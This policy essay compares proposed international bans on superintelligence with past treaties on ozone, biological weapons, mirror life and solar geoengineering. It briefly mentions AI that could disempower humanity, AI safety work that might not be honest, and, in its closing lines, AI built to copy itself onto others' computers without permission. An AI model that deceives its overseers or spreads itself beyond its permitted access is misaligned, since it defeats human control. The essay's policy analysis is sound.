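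These rules gave other countries a reason to join even if they cared little about the ozone layer. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, and the threat to those exports seems to have been an important reason. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that such restrictions work best once enough countries belong, because each new member makes staying out more expensive. The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund to cover their costs. By 2009, every country in the United Nations had joined.

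But the Montreal Protocol was made with the major powers. It could take effect only once at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986, had ratified it, which ensured that the main users were included from the start. The middle-power agreement's threshold is instead based on population and total economic output, so it could take effect without Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, whose influence over chips is far out of proportion to their populations. A test based on shares of the chip supply chain would be closer to the Montreal model.

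The main producers also had less to lose, because chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would give a government the military advantage it hopes for.

AI would also be harder to stop at a border. A customs officer can inspect a refrigerator, but an AI service arrives over the internet, and a car designed with forbidden AI looks like any other car. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with electronics that manufacturers had cleaned with banned chemicals. The finished goods no longer contained the chemicals, and the members decided that restricting trade in these goods was impractical. A coalition could ban large, well-known AI services from its markets, but probably not everything that companies made using them.

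### The claimed right to use force

Both designs go beyond trade. Under Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* defends these rules on the grounds that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement would offer them peaceful alternatives.

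The middle-power agreement would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence against the country responsible.

This claim is legally weak. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a country may strike just before an attack that is clearly about to happen, but few accept strikes against a danger that may develop later. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said would be used to make bombs, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A training run is even further from an armed attack, since its own developers may not know what it will produce. The coalition could not solve the problem by writing a new definition into its treaty, because a treaty cannot take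 away an outside country's rights without its consent, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force this way, but not that it reliably works. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a more determined, secret weapons programme. A government whose data centres had been bombed could respond similarly by building the next ones underground.

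Any such attack would also rely on evidence that is easy to misjudge, as the United States and Britain misjudged the evidence about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Under the draft led by the United States and China, the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. But the council acts by consensus, so it could not rule against either country unless that country agreed.

Force is more plausible in that draft, because two superpowers would be threatening weaker states. Under the middle-power agreement, members would be threatening nuclear-armed countries, one of which protects many of them. US officials are unlikely to believe that Canada and Germany would bomb a data centre in Virginia, and an attempt could start a nuclear war. The provision might also shrink the coalition, since some governments would be willing to restrict chip exports but would refuse to sign anything that seemed to endorse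 an attack on the United States or China.

### Calls for a ban

No government has adopted either design, but proposals for a ban have moved from open letters to parliaments. In October 2025, researchers and public figures published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories ranged politically from Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or what would count as consensus.

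Early in 2026 the British peer Philip Hunt argued that Britain should lead the way to an international moratorium (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to promote an international ban. The campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti leads, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by disabling, evading or displacing human authorities. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the ingredients for such a system.

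More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026: *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing without the government's backing, since bills from individual members rarely become law.

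Two weeks after Sobel, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill sets the threshold for advanced AI at 10^25 operations, and that the head of the department would adjust it every year.

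Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity, or that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second part of that definition might already apply to products on sale, whereas the British definition covers only the more extreme danger. The American bill would also make it national policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. That could matter more to the rest of the world than the domestic ban, because no coalition of middle powers has as much influence over China as the United States does.

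The bills had not passed by early December, and their supporters will have to introduce them again when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could veto a ban, and his administration opposes much weaker rules than those in the bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

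### Calls for oversight

Many of the other proposals that politicians and companies made in late 2026 would not ban superintelligence. Three bills in the US Congress would create a regulator to test advanced models and block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two of them, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, as the strongest and most comprehensive so far. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company released an advanced model. But a company that passed the tests could keep making more capable models indefinitely, whereas a ban would stop it at some point even if it had followed every procedure.

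On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave governments a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres set a deadline, as Axworthy did for landmines in 1996, but he did not offer governments a particular treaty to sign.

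Public opinion is easier to read as support for oversight than for a ban. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Someone can hold that view and still oppose stopping development.

Oversight could nevertheless prepare for a ban, because inspectors and capability tests would be useful under either policy. The first stages of Scher and colleagues' plan consist mostly of sharing information. Miotti, however, argues that slowing down, as several company leaders have proposed, would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That goes too far, since extra time could help researchers find safer methods, but only if they used it well and companies were willing to stop if the research failed.

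### How likely is the catastrophe?

The most basic objection to a ban is that the danger may be small or imaginary. Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Governments take much smaller risks seriously in other fields, including nuclear power.

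Other estimates are far lower. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38 per cent. Those forecasters also badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason to trust their figure less, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The estimates show that many informed people are worried, but they are too unreliable to settle how much a country should give up.

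### What would a ban cost?

Critics also say that a ban would sacrifice cures, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Miotti answers that he wants to prohibit only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. The British bill's central aim is consistent with this, but Scher and colleagues' draft makes exceptions mainly for specialised systems and would rule out the better general-purpose models that most AI companies plan to make.

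The strength of this objection depends on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people now alive is equivalent to 820 million expected deaths, so removing the whole risk would justify a delay of up to about 27 years. Removing a 1 per cent risk would justify a delay of less than three years.

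One assumption favors superintelligence and the other favors the ban. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting. Still, it helps explain why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree sharply about a halt lasting decades.

Some would prefer a short pause in which AI systems helped to solve the safety problem. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a system too weak to be dangerous may not help much, and one able to solve the problem may already be unsafe to rely on. The first concern has become less convincing as AI has taken on more of the research at leading laboratories, but the second remains because researchers would still need a way to tell whether the AI's safety work was honest and correct.

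*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders, such as better software security, than to restrict what it can do. But defence may be impossible against some inventions, or may come too late. A country that uses AI to patch its computers faster may still have no comparable protection against a new disease.

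### Would China simply go ahead?

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), says that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Supporters of an international ban mostly agree that stopping alone would achieve little, but disagree about whether the United States and China could stop together.

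*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race is closer to a trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma of the pessimistic view. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to stop if it were sure that the other had stopped, and continues only because it isn't sure. Reliable inspections could therefore end a trust dilemma, whereas a government in a prisoner's dilemma would look for ways around them. Hunt recalls that in early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, which is the preference of a participant in a trust dilemma.

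Which description is right depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Suppose one country has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue alone, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Continuing makes sense only if its leaders think winning is worth more than a ninth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, since 0.9 × the gain has to exceed 0.1 × the loss. If they put the risk at 1 per cent, winning has to be worth only more than a ninety-ninth of the loss. A president who thinks failure means extinction will probably stop if the risk is 10 per cent, but one who thinks the risk is tiny, or that losing the race would be almost as bad as dying, will not.

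*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model that also includes each country's capacity and the size of the winner's advantage. It finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under some conditions, but that the room for one currently looks limited. Better evidence of the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections. Both governments would have to find the evidence convincing, and each would need to know that the other did.

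### Who would control the controllers?

A ban would give governments a lot of power. Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor data centres, track researchers' employment and interview them about their work. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to watch dissidents, and a democratic one could use them to protect favoured companies.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a successful superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is far away or impossible, the surveillance would have no imminent danger to prevent, and governments rarely give up such powers quickly.

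If the United States and China led the treaty, they would have nearly all the formal control over it, including the right to decide when the danger had passed. A coalition of middle powers would give other countries more influence over that decision but would be much less able to enforce it. Smaller states might reasonably ask for seats on the Executive Council in return for their chip equipment and their cooperation with inspections. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be in the best position to get them.

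## Bans on dangerous biology and on altering the climate

Both designs for a superintelligence ban rely on inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention has never had. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and could take effect only once 22 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had ratified it (Wikipedia, *Biological Weapons Convention*). It took effect in 1975 and now has 189 parties (UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2026). China and France joined in 1984. Israel is probably the most significant country that has never signed.

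### A ban without inspectors

Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Members can therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to spray on a city. Because the rule does not list particular microbes, members have not had to amend it each time engineers learned to make a new one. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, calls the definition resilient and adaptable.

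The condition about quantities is less useful for biological weapons than for chemical weapons, because a vial of bacteria can grow into a dangerous quantity within weeks in a vaccine factory's tanks.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on weapons. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. The government blamed infected meat. Western officials suspected a nearby military compound but had no right to inspect it.

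Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and the biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they worked out where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Livestock had died further along the same line.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. An AI ban without inspections would invite the same suspicion.

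From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat but might learn the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and that year's review conference broke up without an agreement. The American objections had some force, since the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. But inspections could be useful without catching every violator, because regular visits might have made it hard to hide a programme as big as Biopreparat.

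A member can still complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did this in 2022 over Ukrainian laboratories that the United States had supported, but only China voted with it. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, accused NATO, and especially the United States, of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that he offered no documented evidence. The American government accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The convention has no inspectors to investigate either claim.

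The members began another attempt to strengthen the convention in 2022. By the end of August 2026, they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations in seven areas, including verification, for a 2027 review conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a body to follow new science but were still arguing about export controls, because some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse sales. The members do not seem close to adopting compulsory inspections.

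No government today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, so the norm against them is strong. But the Soviet Union never claimed that right either, and it kept its programme secret for nearly two decades.

### How mirror life could be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from building blocks with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every molecule would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

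A mirror bacterium alone in a flask would behave much like its ordinary counterpart. The danger would come from its contact with other living things. Immune systems detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, and mirror molecules mostly would not fit. Later defences depend on cutting up a bacterium's proteins and showing the pieces to other immune cells, but mirror proteins have resisted cutting in experiments. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare these potential failures with inherited disorders that disable parts of the immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment.

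The bacterium would not need toxins or any special way of invading the body. Ordinary bacteria regularly get in through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them, but mirror bacteria might keep multiplying. Outdoors, the viruses that kill most bacteria could not infect them, and many predators would struggle to digest them. Their main difficulty would be finding food, because most natural sugars have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on them. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly but still spread, because so little would kill them.

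Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

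Some of these scientists, including the geneticist George Church, had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Church's book with Ed Regis, *Regenesis*, had described mirror life as a contained system that would not affect other life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*.

Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Creating it within ten years would take effort and funding on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

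### What scientists and governments have done

Most of the response to mirror life so far has been advice. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium and that several philanthropic funders said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for governments to agree on "red lines", perhaps through a dedicated global forum.

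The United States went further in July 2026, when it barred federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote in the policy includes creating mirror organisms in this research (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But according to another footnote, stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded research, would require a new law. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned mirror life research by law.

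Some specialists oppose a ban. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two symposia in Japan. At one, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells if scientists could control them, for example because the cells were too fragile to survive outside a laboratory. Yoshihiro Shimizu, who developed an important tool for building synthetic cells, argued that restricting a field prevents discoveries nobody can predict. At the other symposium, the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa thought a mirror organism that could not make complex nutrients such as biotin or tryptophan would probably die out in the wild before it evolved the ability to make them.

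Furusawa's argument is reassuring about fragile mirror cells but less so about robust ones. Ordinary *E. coli* makes its own biotin and tryptophan, so a mirror copy would too. Cooper and Sweere also argue that making a mirror cell hardier would be much simpler than making the first one, and that someone could remove any weaknesses deliberately built into it. They are not neutral, since Cooper co-wrote the *Science* warning and Sweere works for a fund that its authors set up. But at least one speaker in Japan agreed that someone might "upgrade" a harmless cell.

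### Is it easier to ban something that does not exist?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks mirror life should be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons, because nobody has made it and it offers few benefits. No government would have to destroy a stockpile or close an industry. Mirror molecules may last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and drug companies could still use them because chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

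A ban's success probably depends more on how little the technology offers than on how early the ban comes. Participants in Japan cited human cloning as a rare case in which international restraint has held, partly because its benefits were limited and the ethical objections were not outweighed. The UN's 2005 declaration against cloning is not even legally binding. Governments also banned blinding lasers early, but armies had little need for them.

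The disadvantage of acting early is the lack of direct evidence. One participant in Japan wanted experiments on how mirror life interacts with existing organisms, but those would require creating what a ban is meant to prevent. Biologists can partly get around this by studying how well an ordinary bacterium grows on mirror nutrients, which is safe and poses much the same problem for the bacterium as natural nutrients would for a mirror one. AI researchers have no equivalent symmetry to use.

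To enforce a ban, inspectors would need to recognise forbidden work before anyone finished a living cell. Adamala and colleagues suggest preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, as some companies already screen orders for ordinary DNA.

Some scientists would set the limit earlier, at a mirror ribosome, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ribosomes build a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins for medicine without a living mirror cell, but it would also bring scientists much closer to creating one. An earlier limit gives more warning but blocks more useful research. In Japan, most researchers were reluctant to accept a limit that might cover their own work.

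In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at the think tank RAND doubt that governments would get much warning. They argue that anyone who created mirror life could cause a global catastrophe, so an agreement would be only as strong as its weakest link. They advise the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and warn that agreements limited to allies could provoke the competition such agreements are meant to prevent. Smaller countries could still regulate their own laboratories and prepare a treaty text, but these arguments count against a coalition that deliberately leaves out the major powers.

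The Biological Weapons Convention would already cover mirror bacteria made as weapons. It is less clear that it covers mirror bacteria made by a scientist out of curiosity, because the scientist could claim a peaceful purpose. The convention's members could declare at their 2027 review conference that no peaceful purpose justifies making a mirror organism. The declaration would need consensus, but it would not require amending the convention, because Article I already bans types of agent that have no peaceful justification.

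### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. The most widely discussed method is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in 2025 that such technologies could cool the planet relatively quickly but might have many unintended consequences. The technologies could change rainfall, for example. They would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so if governments suddenly stopped using them after several decades, much of the postponed warming could return within a decade or two.

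The Environmental Modification Convention bans countries from using such methods as weapons. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The United States and the Soviet Union then led negotiations on the convention, which opened for signature in 1977. It has fewer than 80 parties, but they include the United States, Russia and China.

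The convention bans the hostile use of environmental techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean several months, or about a season. Peaceful uses remain legal, so a government that cooled the planet to protect its own harvests would not break the convention, even if the rains then failed in another country. The injured country could complain to the Security Council only if it believed the act was hostile, and any permanent member could veto a response.

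Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed a much broader ban in *Solar geoengineering* (2022). Governments that joined their "non-use agreement" would not deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments or grant patents for it. They would also oppose accepting it as a policy option in international organisations. Biermann and colleagues argue that the world has no fair way to decide on its temperature, that poorer countries would have little control over the decision, and that hopes of a quick fix could weaken efforts to cut emissions.

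African environment ministers called in 2023 for an agreement not to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in early 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to study the technology. African governments, supported by countries including Colombia, Mexico, Fiji and Vanuatu, wanted a commitment to non-use instead, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal when delegates could not agree. Mexico had already announced in January 2023 that it would ban experiments, after an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide there. These governments could form a coalition like the one that banned landmines, but none appears to have called a conference to negotiate a treaty.

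Critics say that a non-use agreement would stop people from learning whether solar geoengineering is safe. Biermann and colleagues would allow ordinary climate research but ban outdoor tests and public funding for the technology, so scientists would depend heavily on computer models and observations of volcanic eruptions. *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), by Edward Parson and colleagues, similarly argues for keeping research and debate open. A government that had done no research might also find it harder to judge the effects if another country started spraying.

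Opponents have already stopped small tests. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles. Other research has continued. In 2025 the British agency ARIA committed about £57 million to studying ways of cooling the climate, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million. If universities followed a ban but private companies found countries that allowed their work, those companies would know the most about the technology and have a financial interest in its use.

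Supporters of non-use reply, fairly, that publicly funded research can also create careers and organisations with an interest in deployment. Governments could ban deployment but allow small, published experiments. That would answer most of the critics' objections, though supporters of non-use would probably see it as a step towards spraying.

### How the cases compare with superintelligence

| | Civilian value | Who could do it | How visible the work is | Could one breach be enough for disaster? |
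|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None, though the same laboratories make vaccines | Many governments and perhaps some small groups | Low | Usually not, but an engineered contagious disease might be |
| Mirror life | Little, apart from mirror molecules that chemists can make anyway | Nobody yet | Low, though purchases may give clues | Yes, if the warnings are right |
| Solar geoengineering | Possibly large, but disputed | Several governments, with new aircraft | High | Probably not, because it takes years of spraying |
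| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous | Nobody yet, but companies in a few countries are trying | Mixed, because large data centres are easier to see than what they are computing | Yes, if the fears are right |

Solar geoengineering would be the easiest to monitor. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018) that a programme would need about 4,000 flights in its first year and 60,000 in its fifteenth. Satellites could detect the particles, most of which would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Other governments would therefore have time to object before the spraying did lasting damage. But Smith and Wagner put the average cost at only about $2.25 billion a year, so a coalition would struggle to stop a large country determined to go ahead.

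Superintelligence would resemble mirror life in its danger but solar geoengineering in its appeal. Secret work on it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business, as secret bioweapons work was at Biopreparat.

The mirror life scientists also had the advantage of raising the alarm before any company depended on making mirror bacteria. It is too late to do that for advanced AI in general, but governments might still act in time on narrower capabilities that no company needs to sell, such as AI designed to copy itself onto other people's computers without permission.
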